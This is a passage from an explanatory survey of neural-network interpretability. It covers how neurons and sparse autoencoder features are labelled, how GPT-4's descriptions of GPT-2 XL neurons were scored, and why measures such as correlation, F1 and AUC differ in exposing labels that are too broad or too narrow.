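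The German words at the top of the "prime factors" neuron's list depended on the text the researchers used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had shown how serious this dependence can be in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They took the final layer's output for a marker that BERT places at the start of each sentence. This output is a set of 768 numbers that serves as a summary of the sentence, and they treated each number as a neuron.

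The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. In the top sentences from novels, characters pulled a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Each list alone would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have had nothing in common.

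To find out how common this is, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, compared with four of 29 random sets. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. One annotator found 1.6 patterns per set, while another found 0.56.

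Random mixtures of the 768 numbers did just as well as single numbers, showing a pattern in 27 of 33 cases. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar summaries, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to be alike. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the same direction leads to a different group of similar sentences in each. A pattern in the top ten may therefore reflect only which sentences happen to lie at the edge.

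They found some signals that held across collections. For each neuron, they divided the sentences of a collection into five equal groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given token rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-token pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within one collection, and for 1.9% in all four. Chance would almost never produce the same result four times, so some of these directions do have a general meaning, but most apparent meanings are local to one collection.

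This problem may be less serious for the French neuron than for the 768 numbers in BERT's summary. Gurnee and colleagues use "neuron" only for numbers that come directly out of an activation function, and BERT's 768 numbers don't. A model could mix those numbers in almost any way and work equally well, so there is little reason to expect each to have a meaning of its own. For neurons in the stricter sense, Gurnee and colleagues found that the 50 best in a layer predicted the phrases in the phrase test better than the 50 best random mixtures.

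The practical warning still applies to both kinds of neuron. Every neuron has a top ten in every collection, even where its class never occurs. In a collection of English novels, the French neuron's top ten might consist of characters with French names. Comparing the size of the activations can help. For 62% of the comparisons between two collections in the BERT study, every activation in one top ten was weaker than every activation in the other. A researcher who uses one absolute threshold for all collections would notice this difference, but would miss it by reading only the top ten from each.

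### Separate ranges of one neuron's activation

A neuron that responds to several classes might still distinguish them by how strongly it responds. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested this idea on models that classify text by topic, emotion or sentiment. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they treated each number in a layer's output as a neuron. For each class, they ranked the neurons by their activations and called the top 30% salient.

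In GPT-2, positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of their salient neurons, whereas two unrelated selections of that size would share 30%. Haider and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that most salient neurons are polysemantic. But a neuron that responds to all film reviews would also be salient for both classes, even though it responds to only one thing.

They then looked at each neuron's activations on one class at a time. The values usually formed a bell curve, and different classes often had different averages, especially in later layers. In early layers the curves overlapped heavily. For each neuron and class, they defined a range:

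average − 2.5 × standard deviation to average + 2.5 × standard deviation

For a perfect bell curve, this range contains nearly 99% of the class's activations. Their method, NeuronLens, sets a neuron to zero only when its activation falls within the range for the class they want to erase. They compared this with setting the same neurons to zero on all inputs. They used half of the neurons in the second-to-last layer for BERT and GPT-2, and 30% for Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the class they tried to erase and on the other classes. "News" has four classes and "articles" has 14.

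| Model and texts | Erased class, whole neurons | Other classes, whole neurons | Erased class, ranges | Other classes, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, articles | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, articles | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Using ranges did about as much damage to the intended class as using whole neurons, and usually less to the others. One exception was GPT-2, whose confidence in the other news classes fell by 22 points with ranges and by 16 with whole neurons. Ranges also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. For the news classes, Llama's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with ranges and to 12.8 with whole neurons.

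Some of the advantage may come from changing fewer activations. The Llama results also suggest that the ranges overlap a lot, since erasing one class still lowered the others' scores by 48 to 66 points. The width of the ranges helps explain this. The next table assumes two classes whose activations follow bell curves of equal width, and shows how many of the second class's activations fall inside the first class's range.

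| Distance between the averages | AUC | Second class's activations inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.76 | 93% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.92 | 69% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.98 | 31% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.998 | 7% |

Even a neuron with an AUC of 0.98 would have almost a third of its activations on the other class set to zero. BERT and GPT-2 may also be favourable cases, because Haider and colleagues had trained both on the classes they tested and intervened close to the output.

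If some neurons do separate classes by ranges of activation, that is a problem for every standard that equates detection with strong activation. Suppose a neuron averages 0 on sports articles, 2 on business articles and 4 on science articles, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each class and equal numbers of articles. Its AUC for business is 0.5, no better than chance, because business articles score above nearly all the sports articles and below nearly all the science ones. Yet the range from 1 to 3 contains 95% of the business articles and about 2% of the others. A high threshold would make this neuron a science detector, but no single threshold would separate business articles from both other classes.

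Haider and colleagues report a real neuron in Llama that behaves somewhat like this. The business articles near the middle of its range are about banks and earnings, those near the top are about software and chips, and those near the bottom are about world affairs. They show only a few articles for each part of the range, so the evidence is only suggestive. It is also unclear whether their method would suit neurons like the French one, whose activation function turns most negative totals into values near zero and so distorts the lower part of any bell curve.

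### How much the strongest activations leave out

The strongest activations of a neuron may also account for very little of its effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in a 50-layer ResNet that classifies ImageNet photographs. They removed one neuron at a time and recorded, for each of 50,000 pictures, how much the network's accuracy and loss changed. Then they sorted the pictures by the neuron's activation and added up the changes, ignoring whether each one helped or hurt. These are the averages over all neurons:

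| Pictures with the strongest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% |

Each of the top 100 pictures contributes more than seven times as much as an average picture, but they are so few that together they contribute only 1.5% of the total. Methods that label a neuron from its top 15 or top 100 pictures therefore describe a very small part of what it does. The curve study found that weak activations are common, and these figures show that in this network they also change the output.

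The figures probably exaggerate the importance of weak activations somewhat. The sum counts effects regardless of direction, so a neuron's small, random effects on thousands of predictions add up instead of cancelling out. Some of the effect outside the top 10% may be this kind of noise, which serves no function that a description could capture.

Oikarinen and Weng propose to describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts that covers its whole range. One neuron in the last group of layers, number 136, responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Its description might look like this, with made-up weights:

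activation ≈ 3.0 × P(snow or skiing) + 1.2 × P(dog)

where each P is the probability that the picture contains the concept. A ski slope would get 3.0, a dog on a sofa 1.2 and a husky in the snow 4.2. The top 15 pictures might all show snow, and anyone who labelled the neuron from them would miss the dogs.

To find the weights, the method first estimates the probabilities for a long list of concepts, either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits a picture. A regression that favours weights of zero then picks out promising concepts. The method adds concepts one at a time, stopping at ten or when another concept no longer improves the predictions enough. It learns from 70% of the pictures and sets aside 20% for the final test.

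In that test, a different SigLIP model predicts the neuron's activation on each picture from the description alone. One score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. For the other, Oikarinen and Weng replace the real activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the network's loss changes:

score = 1 − (change in loss with predicted activations ÷ change in loss with the neuron fixed at its average)

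A perfect description scores 1, and one no better than always predicting the average scores 0. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods, including Network Dissection. The earlier methods scored low, so more than three times their score can still be well short of 1.

Neuron 140 also responds to different things at different activation levels, but all of them are types of bird. Gurnee and colleagues would call this neuron faceted, like one that fires for knives, forks and spoons, though they admit that the line between faceted and polysemantic is subjective. The label "bird" omits which birds activate neuron 140 most. At a high threshold, the label "snow" has high precision for neuron 136, but it doesn't explain why the neuron fires for a dog on a sofa.

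## GPT-2 neurons described by GPT-4

The curve units took months to study, and a large language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, to write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. To test each description, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

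### One neuron from excerpts to score

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, the team gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one, and GPT-4 replied with a short description. The five excerpts contain 320 tokens, or 0.008% of the text. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues later repeated the procedure with other prompts.

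One neuron's description was "days of the week". To score a description, the team gave it to GPT-4 along with new excerpts but without the activations, and GPT-4 estimated each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The table illustrates this with a short excerpt and made-up activations.

| | The | band | plays | on | Friday | and | posts | on | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
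| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.81, even though the description doesn't indicate that the neuron fires on "Facebook". If the excerpt ended at "Friday", the correlation would be 0.99. The score therefore depends heavily on which excerpts the test includes. The real procedure used ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random.

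Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give two reasons for mixing the excerpts this way. Most neurons fire so rarely that a small random sample may contain no activations to predict. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so no short description would fit all their activations, but the team still wanted to know how well the method works on the strongest activations.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding score, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much GPT-2's output changes. They compared this change with the effect of fixing the neuron at its average activation, much as Oikarinen and Weng later did for image networks. Because this score takes far more computation than correlation and gave similar enough results, they mostly used correlation.

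### Scores for 307,200 neurons

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, so GPT-4 described 307,200 neurons. OpenAI's announcement reports that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 and that the vast majority scored poorly. A later count was about 1,700, still less than 0.6% of the neurons. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147. At that correlation, the predictions account for about 2% of the variance in the activations, compared with 64% at 0.8.

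The 1,000 best descriptions score between 0.83 and 0.98, and Lee and colleagues found that most of them describe neurons in the first few layers. In smaller versions of GPT-2, neurons that fire on a single word are also concentrated in the early layers. Naming the word is enough to predict such a neuron's activations, which may be why OpenAI found most of the well-described neurons "not very interesting".

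A low score has several possible causes. The neuron may respond to too many things for a short description, GPT-4 may have missed a pattern that a person would have noticed, or GPT-4 may have written a good description and then predicted badly from it. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI found that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. They also took mixtures of layer-10 neurons and repeatedly adjusted the weights to fit GPT-4's description better, which raised the average score to 0.718. GPT-4 can evidently describe and simulate some mixtures in that layer, so low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves.

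People also approve of descriptions that predict activations badly. Lee and colleagues picked neurons whose original score was above 0.35 and had GPT-4 describe them again. Five of the researchers looked at the neurons' activations and rated these descriptions 4.4 out of 5 on average. But when a weaker model, GPT-3.5, predicted activations from descriptions of a similar selection of neurons, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the real activations. The weaker model probably accounts for some of the gap, but people who look at a neuron's activations are also likely to notice the strongest ones most, as the raters of image units did, and to approve of any description that fits them.

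### The best descriptions on new sentences

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate descriptions with a score of at least 0.8 were, using a random sample of 300 neurons. To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each one. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. To measure precision, they searched a large body of text for tokens that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description. They counted any activation above zero as firing.

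The average recall was 0.64, the precision 0.50 and the F1 0.56. (Huang and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall".) Even in this group, the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons, a neuron on average failed to activate on about a third of the examples that fit its description, and half of its activations were on examples that didn't fit. Pairing neurons with each other's descriptions at random gave an F1 of 0.00, so the descriptions are far better than nothing. Within the group, neurons with higher scores did not tend to have higher F1s (the correlation was −0.1), though the narrow range of scores would weaken any relationship.

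Precision would probably be higher for strong activations than it is with the threshold at zero. In the curve study, weak activations came from a much more varied set of inputs than strong ones, and the same may be true here. Raising the threshold would remove some false alarms but also lower recall, which is already only 0.64.

The "days of the week" neuron missed some days and fired on words that aren't days. It fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but not on "Thursday" in "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery…". It also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed didn't have "on" before them. The neuron therefore seems to respond partly to a grammatical pattern that days and websites share. But it fired on "Wednesday" after "every", so the preposition can't be the whole explanation either.

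GPT-4 described another neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues tested it with pairs of sentences that differ mainly in one adjective, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic" in place of "negligible". The neuron fired about as strongly on the large changes as on the small ones, which suggests that a better label would be "adjectives for the size of a change". Of 100 descriptions with false alarms that the researchers read, at least six had this problem with opposites, including one for a neuron that was described as responding to "below" but also fired on "above".

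Rewording the description could fix such cases. But most of the false alarms were on inputs that were unrelated to the description but had something in common with each other, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) proposes sorting the texts that activate a neuron into groups and describing each group separately. This should account for more of the neuron's activations, but each description would still need a test of recall to establish that the neuron fires on most members of the class described.

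Huang and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations of several neurons with similar descriptions to predict whether a text fits the description. With one neuron, the probe had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.29 for a random neuron. With 16 neurons, it reached 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69. A group of neurons with similar descriptions can therefore predict whether a text fits the description quite well, even if choosing them by description helped little.

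A more basic problem is that the descriptions often don't specify a definite class. It is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, or whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues left ambiguous cases out of their test, so their figures only measure the neurons' performance on the clearer cases.

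### Swapping activations between sentences

GPT-4's descriptions concern what makes a neuron fire, so they could be accurate even if GPT-2 never used the neuron's signal. To test whether the model uses this signal, Huang and colleagues ran it on one sentence but gave some neurons the activations they had on another, a method called an interchange intervention. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a set of neurons carries the year, giving them their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

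They ran such tests on neurons whose descriptions concerned numbers, verbs, places, people's names, expressions of time and plurals, which together cover 27% of descriptions. They ranked the neurons within a layer or group of layers by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, then swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6% and so on. On most tasks, these swaps changed the model's answer no more often than swapping the same number of random neurons. Swapping neurons described as being about numbers had somewhat more effect than swapping random ones.

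A neuron could fail these tests and still detect its class. Both sentences in each test contained a member of the class, such as two countries in a question about capitals. A perfect country detector would fire equally on Canada and France, so swapping its activations would change nothing, even if GPT-2 relied on it to recognise countries. The swap can only have an effect if the neuron distinguishes one country from another, which a detector need not do.

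However, Huang and colleagues also ranked neurons directly by how much more they fired on members of the class than on other tokens, and swapping these neurons had a much larger effect. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% had 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The same objection applies to these neurons, so it can't explain why GPT-4's descriptions did so much worse at finding them.

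They found no task on which changing one neuron changed the answer, which is unsurprising in a model as large as GPT-2 XL. Ablating the French neuron in the smallest Pythia model raised the loss on French text by 8%, but GPT-2 XL has 25 times as many neurons. Changing the model's top answer also usually takes a larger effect than one that slightly raises the loss.

Researchers still use the original score. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists eleven studies that judge descriptions by how well a model can predict activations from them, more than it lists for any other measure. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description.

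### The pets neuron among a thousand pictures

If neurons with correlations above 0.8 can have an F1 of 0.56, at least one of the two measures must be misleading. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures, including the F1 used by Huang and colleagues and the correlation used by Bills and colleagues, and their results help to explain which.

In their pets example, the neuron fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, and only the label "pet" has both perfect precision and perfect recall. Measures that need non-members can't be calculated for "animal", because all six pictures show animals. Suppose we add 994 pictures without animals, none of which activates the neuron. This leaves precision, recall and F1 unchanged, and makes all the classes rare, as most real classes are. The mean difference in the table is the neuron's average activation on the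 class minus its average on everything else, counting activation as 1 when the neuron fires and 0 when it doesn't.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation | AUC | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

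"Pet" scores well above the other labels on F1 and correlation. "Cat" has an AUC of 0.999, even though two of the neuron's three activations are on dogs, because those two pictures make up only 0.2% of the pictures without cats. The mean difference has the same weakness. A researcher who relied on AUC or the mean difference would have almost no reason to prefer "pet" to "cat", and a little noise in the activations could easily put "cat" first.

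### Deleting labels and adding false ones

Oikarinen and colleagues apply this reasoning in two checks, which work for any neuron with a known or well-supported description. The first removes the concept label from half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "cat" for the pets neuron. The second doubles the number of labelled inputs by adding random non-members, which imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal". A measure passes if, in each check, its score falls by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for more than 90% of neurons, both real and idealised.

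The real units included hidden neurons, output neurons and linear probes, tested on web text and on photographs of objects, scenes and birds. Each idealised neuron fires on every member of its class and nothing else. The classes range from about half of the inputs to one in 10,000. The table gives the share of real units for which each measure fell.

| Measure | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Passes |
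|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Precision alone | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Recall alone | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC, with the neuron predicting the label | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| AUC, with the label predicting the neuron | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
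| Mean difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Correlation, with half the sample from top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

The version of the area under the precision-recall curve that passes the checks uses the label to predict whether the neuron fires. The average precision used to rank neurons for a concept does the reverse, using the neuron's activation to predict the label. AUC can also be computed in either direction, and each version fails a different check.

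Precision fails because it cannot detect a description that is too broad, whether or not the class is rare. It measures the share of strong activations that fall on the class, and adding false members to the class can never reduce that share. A judge who sees only the strongest activations cannot detect an overly broad description either.

Rarity causes most of the other failures. The next table shows how much several measures fall for an idealised neuron when half of the labels are removed.

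| Share of inputs in the class | F1 | Correlation | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |

With half of the labels removed, the neuron has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 however common the class is. For a class that covers 0.1% of inputs, AUC falls by only 0.00025, which is less than the 0.001 needed to count. Researchers can't avoid the problem by testing only common classes, because they usually don't know in advance how often a neuron fires.

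When GPT-4 misdescribes a dog neuron, it is more likely to say that the neuron responds to animals than that it responds to dogs and random unrelated things, such as furniture. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the second check with true broader categories in place of random additions, and got almost the same results.

### When half the sample comes from the top

Correlation passes both checks when the inputs are a fair sample, but the scores for GPT-2 came from a sample in which half of the excerpts were highly activating. When Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this by taking 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of a neuron's activations and 25 at random, correlation failed, even though the formula was the same.

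Suppose a class covers 0.2% of inputs and a neuron fires on exactly those. Doubling the class by adding false labels to another 0.2% of inputs lowers the correlation over all inputs from 1 to about 0.71. But in a sample of 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, the correlation has a 95% chance of staying at 1, because the top inputs are all true members and the random ones probably include no false labels. One false label would lower it only to 0.96. Deleting half of the labels is much easier to notice, because about half of the top inputs lose theirs and the correlation in the sample falls to about 0.58.

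Huang and colleagues had made a similar argument using years as an example. A neuron that fires only on "2000" is given the description "2000 and 2001", so the neuron's recall is 0.5 if the two years are equally common. The description's score can fall only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance is 0.5%. Excerpts with high activations don't expose the error, because they contain "2000". EleutherAI, a research group, likewise warns that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a description is too broad.

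This explains how a description can score above 0.8 on correlation and still have a recall of only 0.64, but it explains less of the low precision. The top excerpts should show that a description is too narrow if the neuron's other triggers are among its strongest. If a neuron fires strongly on days and more weakly on many other things, those will be missing from the top excerpts and too rare to appear in the random ones.

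Taking extra excerpts from the top can still be worthwhile, because it guarantees some activations to predict. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that weighting each excerpt by how many others it represents can remove the bias. In the example, each random input would count 499 times as much as each top input. But one false label among the random inputs would then lower the estimate from 1 to about 0.21, when the true figure is 0.71. The estimate would be right only when averaged over many samples, so each neuron needs far more than 25 random inputs.

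### Passing both checks

Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a good measure. Cosine similarity illustrates why passing them isn't enough. It multiplies each activation by its label, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors. Correlation does the same after subtracting each list's average. If the pets neuron's activation rose by 0.1 on all 1,000 pictures, the neuron would distinguish pets from everything else as well as before, and its correlation with "pet" would still be 1, but its cosine similarity would fall from 1 to 0.52.

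Correlation was also the best measure for identifying the right label when a neuron's function is known. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of neuron and label, then measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation averaged 0.88 on a fair sample and 0.66 when half the inputs were those that activated the neuron most. Cosine similarity averaged 0.87, F1 and IoU 0.81, and precision alone 0.67. Most of these neurons are in the final layer, where training ties each one to a class, and the researchers caution that hidden neurons may behave differently.

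The comparison also covers only descriptions of what makes a neuron fire. Even a perfect correlation would not show how the neuron affects the output, which Huang and colleagues investigated with interventions. Evaluating a description of that effect would require other measures.

Even a good measure needs accurate labels for many inputs, including ordinary ones that do not activate the neuron. This is the main reason studies with human raters have looked only at top activations. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) worked out how to spend about $2.20 per neuron and description, and chose to have three raters label each of 180 inputs. The expected error in the correlation was still about 20% to 25%, depending on how one combines the raters' answers. At that price, checking GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons would cost about $680,000.

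## Sparse autoencoder features and the inputs they miss

Many neurons in GPT-2 have poor descriptions because they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found a neuron like this in a small language model of their own. It fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the neurons' activations down into features that each respond to one thing, and looked for detectors among those features.

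### From neurons to learned features

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations on one token, a list of numbers *x*, and approximates them as a sum of features. Each feature has a direction *d*, which is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and an activation *f*, which indicates how much of that pattern is present:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where *b* is a constant. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates the activations from *x* and replaces negative results with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each activation by its direction and adds up the results. Training minimises

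(squared difference between x and the sum) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term in the training loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes every activation, so most features are at zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion samples from a layer with 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. They wanted more features than neurons because they expected the layer to hold its features in superposition.

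Before turning to sparse autoencoders, researchers tried to train language models whose own neurons would be easy to interpret. A small calculation shows why this failed. Suppose exactly one of four equally common features is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model has to guess among three tokens whenever the neuron is off, and its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

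A sparse autoencoder feature outputs one number per token, as a neuron does, so precision, recall and correlation apply to it unchanged. But a neuron is part of the language model, while a feature is the autoencoder's approximation of something in the model, so if a feature misses a member of its class, the error may come from the autoencoder.

### The Arabic-script feature

One of the 4,096 features, A/1/3450, responds to text in Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. To decide how Arabic a piece of text is, Bricken and colleagues calculated a proxy:

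log(probability of the text in Arabic script ÷ probability of the text in the whole dataset)

A token that makes up one in 100 tokens of Arabic-script text and one in 50,000 overall scores ln 500, or about 6.2. A comma that is equally common in Arabic-script text and overall would score zero. The proxy is easy to calculate because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, puts Arabic characters in their own blocks.

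Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The butterfly unit's class is about as rare, but nearly all of that unit's activations at its best threshold were false alarms. The Arabic feature's false alarms are 19% of its activations, even with the threshold at zero.

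Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation correlated with the proxy at 0.74. Bricken and colleagues don't give the recall, but the correlation allows a rough estimate. For a rare class and a feature that is simply on or off, correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall. A precision of 0.81 and a correlation of 0.74 would mean a recall of about 0.68. The real feature's activations vary in strength, so its recall could be somewhat different.

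"Towards Monosemanticity" reports that its Arabic script feature, A/1/3450, misses some Arabic tokens, and that the misses follow a pattern. In a random sample of text, the feature did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", which means "the", and another feature for Arabic script fired in exactly those places. Many Arabic characters are split into two tokens, and A/1/3450 usually fires only on the second, while a third feature fires on the first.

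No single neuron closely matches this feature. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with any Arabic script among their top 20 examples and found one, with a single Arabic example. The feature's activation correlates most with that of a neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. The feature's direction gives a substantial weight to at least 27 neurons, and the three weights largest in magnitude are negative.

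The language model also appears to use what the feature represents. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the feature from the layer's activations in an example text, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, but its prediction of a full stop improved. They found a very similar feature (correlation 0.91) in a second language model trained from a different random start.

The evidence for this feature is much better than for most labeled neurons, but Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because its class is easy to define. Even an easy definition can miss cases. For example, their proxy for DNA sequences missed those containing spaces or punctuation, although the DNA feature activated on them.

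### Features tested on newly written text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without first defining the class of inputs each one should detect. They ran 2 million tokens of text through a model and collected 15 short excerpts that activated each feature, ten of them from its strongest activations. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, then wrote ten new texts that shared whatever the excerpts had in common. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", it would write new sentences about watermelons. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

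Sensitivity is a form of recall in which a language model generates the members of the class. Tian and colleagues did not give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the feature, because in early trials descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Some of the descriptions were too general, as were many of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons.

The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the features tested, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, which means a language model could predict their activations well from a written description. Even so, 82 of these features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight features with interpretability scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero.

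The two scores can disagree because a prediction test with random counterexamples rarely exposes a flawed description, as with GPT-2's neurons, while the sensitivity test uses only texts that should activate the feature.

Tian and colleagues warn that three of the eight zeros may be due to how GPT-4.1-mini wrote the texts. Those texts began with the words that should have activated the feature, so a feature that depends on earlier words would have had nothing to respond to. The ten texts for a feature also came from a single request, so they could easily share this flaw. If the texts were independent, a feature that fired on half of all suitable texts would score zero only about once in 1,000 tests.

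This flaw probably doesn't explain most of the low scores. About 30% of the new texts had five or fewer tokens before the target word. These texts failed to activate the feature more often than the others, but most still activated it. The researchers also had people compare texts with the original excerpts without knowing where each text came from. These raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

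But people can also overlook what a feature responds to. If all the excerpts contain "watermelon" after a number, a reader may notice only the watermelons and expect the feature to respond to a new text that contains the word without a number. The feature would then be a good detector of a narrower class than the reader had in mind. Low sensitivity therefore shows that the obvious label is wrong or incomplete, and finding out whether a better label exists takes further tests.

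Average sensitivity was lower in wider autoencoders, which have more features. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million, so the share of failures roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven types of autoencoder, and in the Gemma autoencoders it persisted when they adjusted for how often features fire.

Tian and colleagues excluded features from these averages if they fired too rarely to yield 15 excerpts, or if they stopped firing on more than 10% of their own excerpts once these were shortened. The second rule excluded 51% of the remaining features in the autoencoders with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. In a separate collection of 112 smaller autoencoders, this rule raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the excluded features may work well in longer texts, so 0.83 could be too low.

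### Why a feature for S misses "short"

One cause of such gaps is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on inputs where a more specific one does. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered it in *A is for Absorption* while studying how Gemma 2 2B names the first letter of a word. They trained a probe for each letter and looked for the autoencoder feature whose encoder direction best matched it. In one autoencoder, the feature for "starts with S" (feature 6510) had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter.

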